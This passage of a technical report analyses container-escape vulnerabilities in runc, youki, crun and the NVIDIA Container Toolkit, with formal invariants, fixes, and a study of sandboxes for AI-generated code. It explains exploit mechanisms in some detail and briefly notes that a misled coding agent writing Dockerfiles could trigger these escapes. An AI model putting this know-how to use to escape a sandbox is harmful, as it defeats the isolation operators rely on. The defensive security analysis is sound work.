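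Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found the original flaw, which required a malicious image. Sarai and a developer with the username lifubang then found more severe variants, some of which worked from inside a running container when an administrator used `runc exec` to run another command there. In some variants, the path of the program to execute went through the leaked descriptor. The kernel looks up that path before it closes the marked descriptors, so the container could start a host binary and then overwrite it, much as in 2019. All the variants could give an attacker full control of the host.

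runc 1.1.12 contains four repairs:

- It fixes the particular leaks, including the one for `/sys/fs/cgroup`.
- Before starting `runc init`, it marks every descriptor except standard input, output and error to close on execve, which guards against future leaks.
- After changing directory, it asks the kernel for the current path. The kernel returns an error if the directory lies outside the process's root, and runc then refuses to continue.
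- Just before the final execve, it closes its internal descriptors outright.

Closing the file descriptors was the hardest fix because the Go runtime keeps a few for its own use and fails without them. The patch has to use Go's internals to recognise these descriptors and leave them open. Open Container Initiative maintainers saw no other complete defence against the execve variants.

The maintainers also examined other runtimes. crun 1.12 leaked no useful descriptor but didn't check the working directory. youki 0.3.1 leaked a descriptor for a host directory, but that directory was the container's own root filesystem, so the leak exposed nothing. The OSV advisory attributes youki's safety to "pure luck", and its use of Rust made no difference.

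In November 2025, runc's developers fixed several more file descriptor leaks and, according to the notes for runc 1.2.9, added tests to detect them "as comprehensively as possible". Four months later, runc 1.4.1 fixed others in error-handling code, which tests easily miss because it runs only when something goes wrong. The developers listed these as ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities.

### An invariant for the descriptor table

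The OCI rule looks at the descriptors open once the new program has started. The 2024 variants show that this is too late, so the check belongs at the step where the runtime calls execve. Call that step $c$, and let $F_c(d)$ be the object behind descriptor $d$ at that step, paired with its kind of access. Descriptors that the kernel is about to close still count. As before, $P$ is the set of extra descriptors that the caller deliberately passed in. Let $R$ be the set that the Go runtime needs. The invariant has three parts:

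$$\mathrm{dom}(F_c) \subseteq \{0,1,2\} \cup P \cup R,$$
$$\forall d \in \{0,1,2\} \cup P:\ F_c(d) \in G,$$
$$\mathrm{cwd}_c \in G.$$

The first part requires that no other descriptors are open. The second requires that the descriptors meant for the container refer only to granted objects, and the third requires the same of the working directory. The proof must also show that no file path can lead through a member of $R$ and that execve closes every member.

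CVE-2019-5736 needs one more condition, because a process's program file is neither a descriptor nor a working directory. Let $\mathrm{Seen}_i$ be the processes that the container can see at step $i$, $\mathrm{exe}_i(p)$ the program file of process $p$, and $S$ the set of files that the container cannot change by any route. Then

$$\forall i\ \ \forall p \in \mathrm{Seen}_i:\ \mathrm{exe}_i(p) \in \mathrm{obj}(G) \cup S,$$

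where $\mathrm{obj}(G)$ is the set of objects in $G$. This must hold from the moment runc enters the container, not just at execve, since code already in the container can act in between. runc's sealed copy satisfies the condition by being in $S$.

Checking a small model would have been enough to find the 2024 flaw. Suppose the model has 16 descriptors beyond the standard three, each of which is closed, refers to something in the container or refers to something on the host. The working directory is either inside or outside the container. That gives $3^{16} \times 2$, or about 86 million, combinations. TLC, the usual model checker for TLA specifications, could search such a model, perhaps with fewer descriptors, since one leak is enough. It would return a short failing run in which a host descriptor is open, pivot_root succeeds and the process changes directory through that descriptor.

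But TLC would find that run only if the model let a path pass through an open descriptor. If the modeller had assumed, as the developers did, that every path stays inside the new root after pivot_root, TLC would have reported no error. The kernel model therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the runc model.

Checking the actual code requires other tools. Gobra, a deductive verifier for Go, could be used on selected functions of runc. For bounded model checking, CBMC would suit crun, which is written in C, and Kani would suit youki, which is written in Rust. Using any of these tools would require writing models of the kernel calls, including chdir, pivot_root, close and execve.

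Go's vulnerability database lists the runc functions involved in CVE-2024-21626. They include the function that starts a container, the two start-up routines for new and existing containers, the function that marks descriptors for closing, and the code that opens cgroup files. The order of steps within execve also matters. According to a comment in runc 1.4's source, older kernels reset one of a process's protections at the wrong point, which contributed to an earlier flaw, CVE-2016-9962.

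In runc 1.4, the call that closes the descriptors comes immediately before the call to execve. The developers forbid any file operation between the two calls, because Go's automatic clean-up of unused files could close the wrong descriptor if the program opened another file after the first call. Go programs normally have several threads, so the last part of the proof would have to show that no thread breaks this rule, or state it as an assumption.

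### Hooks and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A hook entry in config.json contains the path of a program, its arguments and, optionally, its environment. A `createContainer` hook runs after the runtime has created the mount namespace but before pivot_root, while the host's files are still accessible. A `startContainer` hook runs inside the container shortly before the container's main program starts.

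Runtimes have not always called hooks when the specification required. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023) changed the rule for one kind of hook "to match reality", because runtimes did not call it when version 1.0 said they must. In 2026 runc's developers corrected the timing of another kind.

A container that uses a GPU needs access to the GPU's device files and to libraries that match the host's driver, but whoever builds the image cannot know which driver version the host will have. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit therefore adds hooks to config.json that prepare each container as it starts. One of them, `enable-cuda-compat`, supports programs built for a newer version of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs) than the host's driver provides.

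These hooks run with host privileges and handle files from an image that may be hostile. runc's working-directory check and final closing of descriptors do not cover them, because those steps apply to the process that becomes the container's program, and a hook is a separate program. A proof about runc would have to treat each hook as trusted or verify it separately.

NVIDIA's description of CVE-2025-23266, quoted in Rapid7's *Red Hat* (2025), places the flaw in "some hooks used to initialize the container". Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes it to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook starts. Some of these variables make Linux load an extra library into a program. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious image could supply both the variable and the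 library, and the `enable-cuda-compat` hook would then run the library's code as root on the host.

The toolkit trusted the environment in which its hook started, so code from the image had the host's authority before the container's own program began. This violated property 2, but the formula for that property checks only the moment when the program starts, so it would have missed the flaw.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 and affects the toolkit up to version 1.17.7. In CDI mode, which uses a standard format to describe devices, only versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable, according to BeyondMachines. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* lists the fixed versions as toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1, which installs the toolkit on clusters. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but its upgrade advice treats earlier versions as the vulnerable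 ones. Administrators who couldn't upgrade could disable the hook instead. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* reports that RHEL AI was not vulnerable because it didn't rely on this hook.

### How the image's variables reached the hook

The blogger kidbomb traced the leak to runc in *CVE-2025-23266*. Up to version 1.2.6, `runc init` copied all the container's environment variables into its own environment. It then started hooks through Go's standard library, which by default gives a new process a copy of its parent's environment. A hook with no environment of its own therefore received the container's variables. kidbomb confirmed this with runc 1.2.5 and found that the leak was gone by version 1.3.1.

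The change that stopped it was mainly meant to make runc faster. In *libct*, runc developer kolyshkin (2024) proposed passing the variables directly to the container's program, which cut the time to run a command with a very large environment from about 62 to 22 milliseconds. kolyshkin also mentioned "ugly side effects" of the old method, giving a library-loading variable as an example. The developers merged the change in January 2025 for runc 1.3, four months before Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA.

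The underlying default is older, and developers knew about it. In *Clear hook environ variables on empty Env*, lifubang (2024) proposed a fix, arguing that under the OCI specification a hook with no listed environment should start with an empty one. kolyshkin noted that crun also passed on its own environment and called this "obviously wrong". Both developers worried that a fix might break tools that depended on the old behaviour. The proposal was still open when lifubang revised it in December 2024.

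### A rule for image-supplied values

The missing rule is that no value supplied by the image may reach the environment of a privileged process. Let $q$ be a hook that runs outside the container, $\mathrm{Env}_q(t)$ its environment in run $t$, and $\mathrm{rest}(t)$ every input except the image's variables. Then

$$\forall t,t' \in T:\ \mathrm{rest}(t)=\mathrm{rest}(t')\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Env}_q(t)=\mathrm{Env}_q(t').$$

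If two runs differ only in the image's environment variables, the hook must receive the same environment in both. This is a form of observational determinism. Linux's scheduling is less of an obstacle than it was for whole containers, because a hook's environment should not depend on timing. A tester can look for violations by starting a container twice, once with an extra variable in the image and once without, and comparing what the hook receives. A verifier could use self-composition to cover all variables.

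The rule must be stricter for runc because the engine combines the image's environment variables with the operator's in a single list before runc reads config.json. Since runc cannot tell which variables came from the image, the checker must treat the whole list as untrusted.

Taint analysis, which follows marked values through a program's code, takes less effort. CodeQL can do this for Go. The analyst would mark the container's environment list as the source and a hook's environment as the forbidden destination. In the old runc code, the values reached the hook indirectly. They went into the environment of `runc init`, and Go's library then copied them to the hook because the hook's environment field was empty. An analysis that doesn't model both steps will miss the leak. The analysis also has to cover the NVIDIA code that writes the hook entry, since setting an explicit environment there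 would have prevented the inheritance.

The rule would still flag newer versions of runc. In runc 1.3.3, Debian's *env.go* still copies the container's PATH variable into runc's own environment because runc needs it to find the container's program. PATH lists the directories to search for commands, so a hook that inherits it and runs a command by its bare name might run the wrong one. `startContainer` hooks also receive the container's environment by default in runc 1.4, but they run inside the container, so the rule does not apply to them. In *config*, Schauer (2025) proposed a cleaner design for Proxmox, a server platform that uses LXC. The patch gives hooks and the container separate environment settings.

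An image can also influence a hook without using environment variables. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267* describes a related flaw in `update-ldcache`, the toolkit hook that updates a container's index of shared libraries. A malicious image could include a link that misdirected the hook and possibly corrupted data. The flaw involves no environment variable, so the rule would not catch it. The relevant requirement is property 4, that every write must land on the object the configuration names.

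## Path races in runc: the November 2025 vulnerabilities and their repair

For years, runc has had the same weakness that let a link misdirect NVIDIA's `update-ldcache` hook. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three vulnerabilities in which runc mounted or wrote to the wrong file because another process had changed what a path referred to. Each has a severity score of 7.3 and violates property 4, host integrity.

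### How Linux finds the file behind a path

When a program opens `/dev/pts/0`, the kernel starts at the process's root directory and looks up `dev`, then `pts` inside `dev`, then `0` inside `pts`. Three things can redirect this lookup. A symbolic link contains another path, which the kernel follows before continuing, and if that path begins with a slash, the lookup restarts at the process's root. The name `..` leads to the parent directory. A mount point leads to the top of another filesystem. Which object the program opens therefore depends on the state of each directory, link and mount along the route when the kernel reaches it.

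The file that a path leads to also depends on the root directory of the process opening it. Suppose a container's filesystem is at `/srv/c1` on the host and contains a link called `data` that points to `/etc`. A program inside the container follows the link to the container's own `/etc`. Before pivot_root, however, runc's root directory is still the host's, so if runc opens `/srv/c1/data/settings`, it gets the host's `/etc/settings`.

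The files in `/proc` have no stored contents. Reading or writing one runs kernel code, and a write to a file under `/proc/sys` changes a kernel setting. Some of these settings apply to the whole host. For example, `/proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern` can name a program for the kernel to run when a process crashes, and the kernel runs it with full host privileges even if the crash happened in a container. A write to `/proc/sysrq-trigger` can halt the machine. `/proc` also contains links whose target depends on the process that follows them. `/proc/self` leads each process to its own entry, and `/proc/self/fd/3` leads directly to the object the process has open as descriptor 3.

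### Check, swap, use

A small model with two processes shows why checking a path first does not help. The runtime checks that a path leads to a safe object (step $C$), then gives the same path to the kernel to mount or write to (step $U$). The attacker, a process in another container that shares the directory, swaps the object for a link (step $S$). The runtime's steps stay in order, so $S$ can happen before $C$, between $C$ and $U$, or after $U$.

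| Order | What the check finds | What the runtime acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S, C, U$ | The link | Nothing | The runtime refuses |
| $C, S, U$ | The safe object | The link's target | Violation |
| $C, U, S$ | The safe object | The safe object | Correct |

Checking again afterwards doesn't fix this. Suppose the runtime makes a second check $C'$ after $U$, and the attacker takes a further step $R$ that restores the original object. The two processes can now interleave in 10 ways. In the order $C, S, U, R, C'$, both checks succeed although the runtime acted on the wrong object. In the order $C, S, U, C', R$, the second check detects the link, but the runtime has already made the mount.

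$m$ runtime steps and $k$ attacker steps can interleave in $\binom{m+k}{k}$ ways. With 10 steps each, there are 184,756 interleavings, more than ordinary tests are likely to cover.

### Earlier races in runc

CVE-2019-19921 shared most elements of the 2025 flaws. According to the security company Corgea's *opencontainers runc contains procfs race condition with a shared volume mount*, an attacker needed control of two containers that shared a volume, one of which had a root filesystem where `/proc` was a link into that volume. The attacker could then make runc set up the container without applying its security labels or hiding sensitive files in `/proc`. Fluid Attacks' *Race condition In github.com/opencontainers/runc/libcontainer* quotes the developers' warning that their fix was "effectively a hot-fix" with known ways around it.

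CVE-2021-30465 followed two years later and let an attacker swap a link into place while runc was mounting. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2021-30465*, the flaw affected runc versions before 1.0.0-rc95, and the attacker had to create several containers with a fairly specific mount configuration. CVE-2024-45310 was milder because an attacker could make runc create files in the wrong place but could not erase existing ones. The developers fixed each flaw where it occurred, but runc continued to use paths elsewhere.

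### Masked paths: CVE-2025-31133

Some files in `/proc` reveal information about the host. For example, `/proc/kcore` gives access to the kernel's memory. An engine lists such files under `maskedPaths` in `config.json`, and runc hides each one by mounting something harmless over it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), runc covers a directory with a new read-only filesystem and a file with the container's own `/dev/null`, a device that discards whatever a program writes to it.

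runc normally creates `/dev/null` itself while it builds the container, and the developers assumed that it was still the same device when runc came to use it. If an attacker had replaced it with a link in the meantime, runc mounted the link's target instead and left it writable. This step comes after pivot_root, so the link could not lead directly to a file on the host's disk. It could lead to `core_pattern`, though, and an attacker who can write to that setting can take over the host.

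While the developers worked on a fix, lifubang found a second mistake. If an attacker deleted `/dev/null`, the mount failed with a "no such file" error. runc deliberately ignored this error to allow for configurations that mask a file the kernel doesn't provide, but the error is the same whether the missing file is the one to hide or the one to cover it with. runc therefore started the container with those files exposed. This variant leaks information without giving the attacker control of the host, because runc protects the most dangerous files by making them read-only, not by masking them. Ignoring the error also broke the OCI rule about settings that a runtime cannot apply.

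Before the repaired runc masks a file with the null device, it verifies that the device is real by checking the fixed pair of numbers Linux uses to identify it. If masking fails, runc ignores the error only when the file to hide is missing.

### The console mount: CVE-2025-52565

If config.json specifies a terminal, runc allocates a pseudo-terminal, which has two connected ends. The engine uses one end to send input and read output. The container's program uses the other, which appears as a numbered file such as `/dev/pts/0`, and runc mounts that file at `/dev/console`.

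The developers assumed that the numbered file was still the terminal that runc had just allocated. As with the masks, an attacker could put a link there and runc would mount the link's target. This was made worse because runc mounts the console before it masks or write-protects anything. According to OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025), a file that runc was about to protect at its usual path therefore remained writable at `/dev/console`. The flaw affected runc from version 1.0.0-rc3.

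Linux has had a way to avoid this race since 2017, when Sarai added a request called TIOCGPTPEER. It opens the second end of a pseudo-terminal from the first, without looking up a path. LXC's developers adopted it almost at once. runc's developers thought it impractical because runc leaves no process running to monitor the container. They found a workable design only while preparing the 2025 advisory. They also wrote a safe substitute for kernels older than 4.13, which lack the request.

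The same investigation turned up a risk in `os.Create`, Go's standard function for creating a file. If the file already exists, `os.Create` empties it, and if the path ends in a link, it follows the link. A swapped link could therefore make runc erase a host file. The developers found some suspicious uses but none they could exploit, and added an automatic check that rejects any new use of the function in runc.

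### Redirected writes to /proc: CVE-2025-52881

runc applies several restrictions by writing text to files in `/proc`. To give a process its AppArmor or SELinux label, which determines what those access-control modules let it do, runc writes the label to a file under `/proc/self/attr`. It sets kernel options by writing to files under `/proc/sys`. The 2019 attack had diverted a label into an ordinary file, where it had no effect, so the developers made runc check that the destination was in a genuine procfs, the filesystem behind `/proc`.

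That check was too weak. Let $x$ be the file that runc is about to write to, $f$ the one it intends, and $\mathrm{Proc}$ the set of all procfs files. The 2019 repair established

$$x \in \mathrm{Proc},$$

but property 4 requires $x = f$. According to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), an attacker could send the label to a different procfs file that ignores what it receives. The container's program then ran with runc's own label, which under AppArmor usually means no restriction at all.

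An attacker could also choose a destination where the text would do damage. If runc writes the name of Docker's default AppArmor profile to `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, the host crashes. Kernel options are even more dangerous because their values are free text. If runc wrote an attacker's chosen value to `core_pattern`, the attacker could escape from the container without using either of the other two flaws.

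runc's developers had known that such an attack was possible and had described a fuller defence at conferences as future work. lifubang and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker each reported the flaw before that defence was ready. The developers then audited every write operation in runc. They found no other dangerous ones, but they were still considering static analysis to catch this kind of mistake automatically.

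### Which containers were exposed

All three attacks require a container with a custom mount configuration and another process that can alter a shared mount while runc is working. Tiigi showed that a Dockerfile, the script from which Docker builds an image, can meet both requirements because it can specify that several containers run in parallel with shared mounts. Coding agents often write Dockerfiles, so a platform that builds them on a shared host gives a misled agent the means to carry out these attacks. The maintainers advise avoiding untrusted images, which is hard for such a platform to do.

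The advisories also assess which common protections would have helped.

| Protection | Masked paths | Console mount | Redirected writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace without the host's root user | Blocks the most serious effects | Blocks the most serious effects | Not listed as a defence |
| Ordinary user and `noNewPrivileges` | Blocks writes to the dangerous files | Blocks writes to the dangerous files | Not listed as a defence |
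| Default AppArmor profile | Blocks writes under the usual masks | Does not help | Does not help |
| Default SELinux policy | Does not help | Blocks writes | Probably does not help |
| Rootless runc | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Blocks the privileged writes |

An attacker who first used CVE-2025-52881 to remove the label could get past either AppArmor or SELinux, although the two look complementary here. User namespaces and non-root users help with the first two flaws because the host's root user owns the dangerous `/proc` files. They are not listed as mitigations for redirected writes because runc performs those writes with its own privileges.

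The Python job has no terminal, so the console flaw would not have affected it. Its user namespace would have stopped it from using the masked-path flaw to change the host's settings. It would have been safe from redirected writes only if no other container could alter its filesystem during setup.

Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fix all three flaws. The developers did not release a fix for the 1.1 series, which they no longer support.

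### Holding a descriptor instead of a path

For many path operations, the patched runc now opens the object once ($O$), verifies the object behind the resulting descriptor ($V$), and then acts on it through the same descriptor ($U$). The attacker's swap can occur at four points relative to these steps.

| Order | Object behind the descriptor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $S, O, V, U$ | The link's target | Verification fails and the runtime refuses |
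| $O, S, V, U$ | The safe object | Correct |
| $O, V, S, U$ | The safe object | Correct |
| $O, V, U, S$ | The safe object | Correct |

The violation has gone, and it does not return if the attacker takes more steps. Write $T_i(p)$ for the object that path $p$ leads to at step $i$. With a path, the runtime tests $T_C(p)$ and uses $T_U(p)$, which can differ whenever someone changes the directory tree in between. With a descriptor, it tests and uses the same object:

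$$\mathrm{tested} = \mathrm{used} = T_O(p).$$

A later swap changes where the path leads, but the descriptor still refers to the object that the runtime opened. This argument holds for any number of swaps, so it is a deductive proof about the model.

The model treats opening a path as a single step, but the kernel looks up one component at a time, and an attacker can act between lookups. The model also assumes that the runtime can recognise the right object. The runtime can identify a null device by its major and minor numbers, but it has no similar way to tell one ordinary directory in an image from another.

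openat2, a system call available since Linux 5.6, deals with much of this. The caller supplies a descriptor for a starting directory and a set of restrictions on the lookup. With the restriction RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, the kernel treats the starting directory as the root for the whole lookup, so neither an absolute link nor `..` can lead outside it. In the earlier example, `data` would lead to `/srv/c1/etc` even though runc's own root was still the host's. If someone renames a directory or changes a mount while the kernel is stepping up through `..`, the call may fail with an error that tells the caller to try again.

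A scoped lookup can still find the wrong object inside the container, which also violates property 4. The runtime must therefore verify the object's identity as well, if it has a recognisable one.

Files in `/proc` need special care because the descriptor method itself can depend on them. Some system calls accept only a path, so a runtime has to pass them a descriptor as `/proc/self/fd/N`. If an attacker has put something else at `/proc`, that path leads to the wrong place. A runtime can guard against this by opening the top of `/proc`, checking that it is the root of a real procfs, and then looking up the file beneath it without following links or crossing mount points. The lookup must not cross mount points because an attacker can also mount one procfs file on top of another. runc's patches added a safe interface for `/proc`, which runc now uses to write labels and kernel options.

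LXC apparently avoids the redirected writes by using the host's `/proc` throughout. runc's developers chose the container's `/proc` because of CVE-2016-9962, an earlier flaw that let a container access file descriptors that a runtime process held open. Each project's developers accepted one weakness and avoided the other, so a proof about either design has to cover both.

### What the safer lookups cost

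The new lookups sometimes failed when there was no attack. Other programs on a busy machine constantly rename files and change mounts, which can make openat2 fail just as an attack would. runc originally limited each lookup to 32 tries so that an attacker could not keep it retrying forever. Some vendors then found that containers occasionally failed to start with the message "possible attack detected".

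Sarai provoked this by renaming files in tight loops on all 16 cores of a laptop and estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3 per cent. If that figure applied to a single lookup and the attempts were independent, each attempt would have failed with probability $q$, where $q^{32} = 0.03$. That gives $q \approx 0.90$, and runc would need about 126 attempts to reduce the failure rate to one in a million. The released fix raises the number of attempts and then keeps retrying until a time limit. Sarai then ran more than 50,000 tests in a loop without a failure.

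Failing to start is the safe outcome, but a runtime that never started a container would satisfy all the safety properties. A useful specification must therefore also require ordinary containers to start.

The patches also broke some valid configurations. The patched runc rejected images in which a mount's destination was a link to a nonexistent file, until the developers added a safe way to support such links. According to runc's changelog, another of the patches set the wrong permissions on some in-memory filesystems, an error that later releases corrected.

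### libpathrs and a missed path in 2026

The developers have since moved more of this work into libpathrs, the Rust library for path safety. The official runc binaries and default build have used it since 1.5.0-rc.1 in March 2026. Anyone compiling runc can still leave it out and use a smaller Go library for the lookups, but the developers plan to require libpathrs in runc 1.6. The Open Container Initiative specifies libpathrs 0.2.4 or later.

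A library protects only the operations that use it, and Sarai (2026) announced in *CVE-2026-41579* that two functions in runc still built a path by joining strings. When runc prepares the container's `/dev` directory, it removes any existing file called `ptmx` and creates a few standard links. If the image's `/dev` was a link, runc could make these changes in a host directory instead. This required no race, because the link could already be in the image.

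*ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6*, a report of the same flaw by an unreleased Anthropic model, shows that runc mounted `/dev` and created its devices through restricted lookups, which correctly kept the link inside the container. runc then called the two older functions, which followed the link to the host. All of this happened before `pivot_root`.

Severity ratings for the flaw differ. Anthropic's model and the security firm that reviewed its report both rated it high, partly on the grounds that an attacker could delete the host's `/dev/ptmx` and stop new terminals from opening. Sarai rated it 3.3 out of 10, arguing that an image aimed at the host's `/dev` makes runc stop with an error before it reaches the faulty code, and that in other directories an attacker can create only links with fixed names and targets. Sarai's account is more convincing on the disputed point, because the test Anthropic describes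 used a temporary directory rather than the host's `/dev`.

Docker users were not exposed, because Docker covers the image with a read-only layer that hides such a link. Podman and containerd do not add this layer. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-41579*, lists runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0 as fixed.

The repair gives each of the two functions an open descriptor for the root filesystem directory, which it must work from. Before, each could obtain the directory's location as text. The November 2025 check for unsafe code would not have caught the old version because it rejected only `os.Create`, and these functions used `os.Remove` and `os.Symlink`. The developers had planned to audit Go's other file functions next. A stricter rule forbidding privileged code from changing the filesystem through a plain text path would have flagged both functions, and a tool could enforce it across all of runc.

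### The same mistakes in Rust and C

Go's memory safety did not prevent runc's path flaws, and Rust's stricter compiler did not prevent the three comparable flaws that youki, the Rust runtime, had in 2025.

The earliest vulnerability, in youki, could give access to the host's root filesystem if `/proc` and `/sys` in the image were links, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-54867* (2025). Kodem's *CVE-2025-54867* adds that runc refused to create such a container, while youki created it. youki 0.5.5 fixes the vulnerability.

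The other two resemble the runc flaws of November 2025, and youki's developers found them after a warning from runc's maintainers. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-62161* (2025), youki checked whether the container's `/dev/null` was a link before mounting it over a masked file, but an attacker could replace it after the check. This is the order $C, S, U$ in the model. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-62596* (2025), youki checked only that it was writing an AppArmor label somewhere in procfs, as runc had done since 2019, so the label could end up in the file that sets the machine's hostname. youki 0.5.7 fixes both.

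GitLab's database gives both youki flaws the maximum score of 10 and runc's masked-path flaw 8.2. The difference is weak evidence about the languages, because the youki scores are for someone attacking over a network without privileges, while the runc score is for someone with limited access to the machine.

crun, which is written in C, has had path flaws as well. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-24965* describes one in its krun handler, where a malicious image could cause crun to create or change files on the host. crun 1.20 fixed it. The more recent OSV's *CVE-2026-47766* closely resembles runc's `/dev` flaw of the same year. crun opened the image's `/dev` directory without the O_NOFOLLOW option, which tells the kernel to refuse a link, and so created devices and links outside the container's filesystem. The bundle had to leave `/dev` without a mount of its own. crun 1.28 fixed it.

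These cases show that memory safety does not protect against path flaws. They do not show that it is useless, since a list of path flaws naturally contains no memory errors. Rust's compiler prevents one part of a program from changing a value while another part relies on it staying the same. A runtime needs a similar guarantee for directories, but the compiler controls only the program's own memory, and another process can change a directory at any time. A direct translation of crun's faulty line into Rust would have the same flaw, because Rust's standard function for opening a file also follows links by default.

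## The shared Linux kernel: attack surface measured and isolation tested

Every repair described so far changes code that runs before the container's program starts. After execve, the runtime has finished its work and the script makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let the script escape even if the runtime is correct and config.json was written carefully. The risk depends on how much of the kernel the script can reach and whether namespaces keep containers isolated from each other.

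### Five products on one server

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-generated code. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but the code for repeating its measurements is public. Three of the products use microVMs: arrakis runs on Cloud Hypervisor, e2b on Firecracker and microsandbox on libkrun. The other two are gVisor and daytona, which uses runc through Docker.

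All five ran on the same rented server, with Ubuntu 24.04, Linux 6.8 and default settings. The threat model assumes a single operator running untrusted code on their own machine. It excludes attacks by one customer on another, timing leaks and attacks on the control software, and the tests included no escape attempts. The results therefore provide little evidence about noninterference (property 5).

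The study measured exposure by running a short Python script that loads the data libraries pandas and numpy 100 times in each product and recording the system calls that reached the host. It also recorded the size of each seccomp filter, tried 14 risky kernel features from inside each sandbox, and ran 28 probes for details of the host.

| Product | Engine | Different host calls | Total host calls | Calls the filter allows | Risky features reached (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) |
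|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | 2,658 | Could not be read | 12 | 1 |
| e2b | Firecracker | 13 | 16,658 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 25 | 15,834 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 1,300,859 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| daytona | runc | 62 | 908,163 | No filter | 11 | 10 |

### What 8 and 62 system calls measure

The recordings attach at different layers, so runc's count, nearly eight times Cloud Hypervisor's, does not show that runc exposes eight times as much of the kernel. In daytona, the recording shows the script's own system calls to the host kernel. In a microVM, the script's calls go to the guest kernel, so the recording shows only the virtual machine monitor's calls to the host. In gVisor, it shows the calls made by the Sentry, the program that stands in for a kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against comparing the totals for this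 reason but treat the counts of different calls as directly comparable. Those counts can be compared only as a measure of how many different host system calls were used during one harmless job.

A hostile script isn't limited to the calls that pandas needs. In daytona, which has no filter, it can try any call the kernel offers, so 62 far understates the exposure. In a microVM, an attacker who takes over the monitor can make any call the monitor's filter allows. The size of the filter is therefore the better measure, and it is 55 calls for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor.

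Even that number doesn't reflect how much code each call runs. A virtual machine monitor runs its guest through a single system call, ioctl, which executes much of KVM, the host kernel's virtualisation code. Cloud Hypervisor also uses io_uring, which lets a program queue disk operations in shared memory. A system call trace doesn't list those operations individually, which may partly explain why Cloud Hypervisor's count is only 8.

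The result in the filter column depends on which threads are checked, because Linux attaches seccomp filters to individual threads. Cloud Hypervisor's main thread has no filter, so the study's earlier runs classed arrakis as unfiltered. Checking every thread revealed a filter on 32 of the 33. The study's tool could not extract the list of permitted calls from those threads, so the size of the filter is unknown.

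### Whose kernel does the script reach?

Each of the 14 risky features has been involved in past attacks on Linux or containers. They include loading BPF programs (small programs that run inside the kernel), creating user namespaces and opening `/dev/kvm`, the device that controls virtual machines. A feature counts as reached if a kernel passed the request to the code that handles it, whether or not an attack would then succeed.

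In a microVM, that kernel belongs to the guest, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it controls the guest but still has to get past the monitor or the hypervisor. Daytona uses the host's kernel, so the same attack would give the attacker control of the server. Despite this difference, daytona scored 11, the same as microsandbox, which runs code in a virtual machine. Ranking the products by this score, which puts arrakis below daytona, therefore doesn't show which are harder to escape.

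Firecracker's tight filter doesn't explain e2b's low score of 7, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute the score to it. The filter applies to the Firecracker process on the host, and the guest's system calls never pass through it. More likely causes are the options e2b uses to build its guest kernel or the permissions of the user inside the guest.

arrakis has the highest score partly because its guests can open a working `/dev/kvm` and so could run virtual machines of their own. The guest's kernel answers those requests too. But running one virtual machine inside another makes the host's KVM code do extra work on the guest's behalf, so switching this option off would take some host code out of reach.

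### A runc product without a seccomp filter

The filter is missing in daytona's row because daytona chose to run without it, not because of runc. Docker normally gives runc a filter that blocks every system call not on a list. In the Docker release that daytona installs, the list permits 361 calls unconditionally, more than four times as many as gVisor's filter. Docker's filter still blocks an ordinary container from using several of the 14 features, such as mounting a filesystem.

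daytona's source code sets an option called `Privileged: true` whenever it creates a container, and that option tells Docker to leave the filter out. The source code is better evidence here than the measurement. The authors read the filter's status from a process they label `runc init`, and runc installs the filter as one of its last steps before execve, so a reading taken too early would show no filter in any container.

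The same option disables AppArmor and rules out user namespaces and `noNewPrivileges`. daytona also provides no way to limit the number of processes. An operator therefore can't add five of the seven protections the study considered without changing daytona's code. Four of those five are in the Python job's configuration or would normally accompany it. Replacing runc with a verified version wouldn't add any of the five, because it would build the same container.

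Most of daytona's ten leaks, by contrast, would remain even with better settings. The script could read the processor model, total memory, kernel version and serial numbers of the server's disks, because Linux has no namespace for any of these. Serial numbers are permanent, so comparing them could show that two scripts run weeks apart had shared a machine. One of the ten results was unstable, because whether the list of disk partitions counted as a leak depended on devices that earlier sandboxes had left attached to the host.

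### Testing whether one container affects another

*KIT* (Liu, Gong and Fonseca, 2023) turns the definition of noninterference into a test of Linux's namespaces. The tool runs a "sender" program in one container and then a "receiver" in another. It restores the machine to its starting state, runs the receiver alone, and compares the results of the receiver's system calls in the two runs. A difference means that the sender left a trace the receiver could detect. Ordinary kernel testing looks for crashes and memory errors, so it can miss a namespace bug in which a missing check only causes a wrong result.

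The difficulty is choosing which pairs of programs to test. The researchers started with 98,853 small programs generated by Syzkaller, a widely used tool for testing kernels. These form about 9.8 billion ordered pairs. KIT ran 31.3 tests a second, so trying every pair would have taken almost ten years.

KIT narrows the search by looking at the kernel's memory. The sender can affect the receiver only through something in the kernel that the sender writes and the receiver reads. KIT therefore runs each program by itself on a kernel that records every relevant memory access, always from the same saved state so that the addresses match. If $W(S)$ is the memory that the kernel writes on behalf of sender $S$ and $R(Q)$ the memory it reads on behalf of receiver $Q$, KIT keeps the pair when

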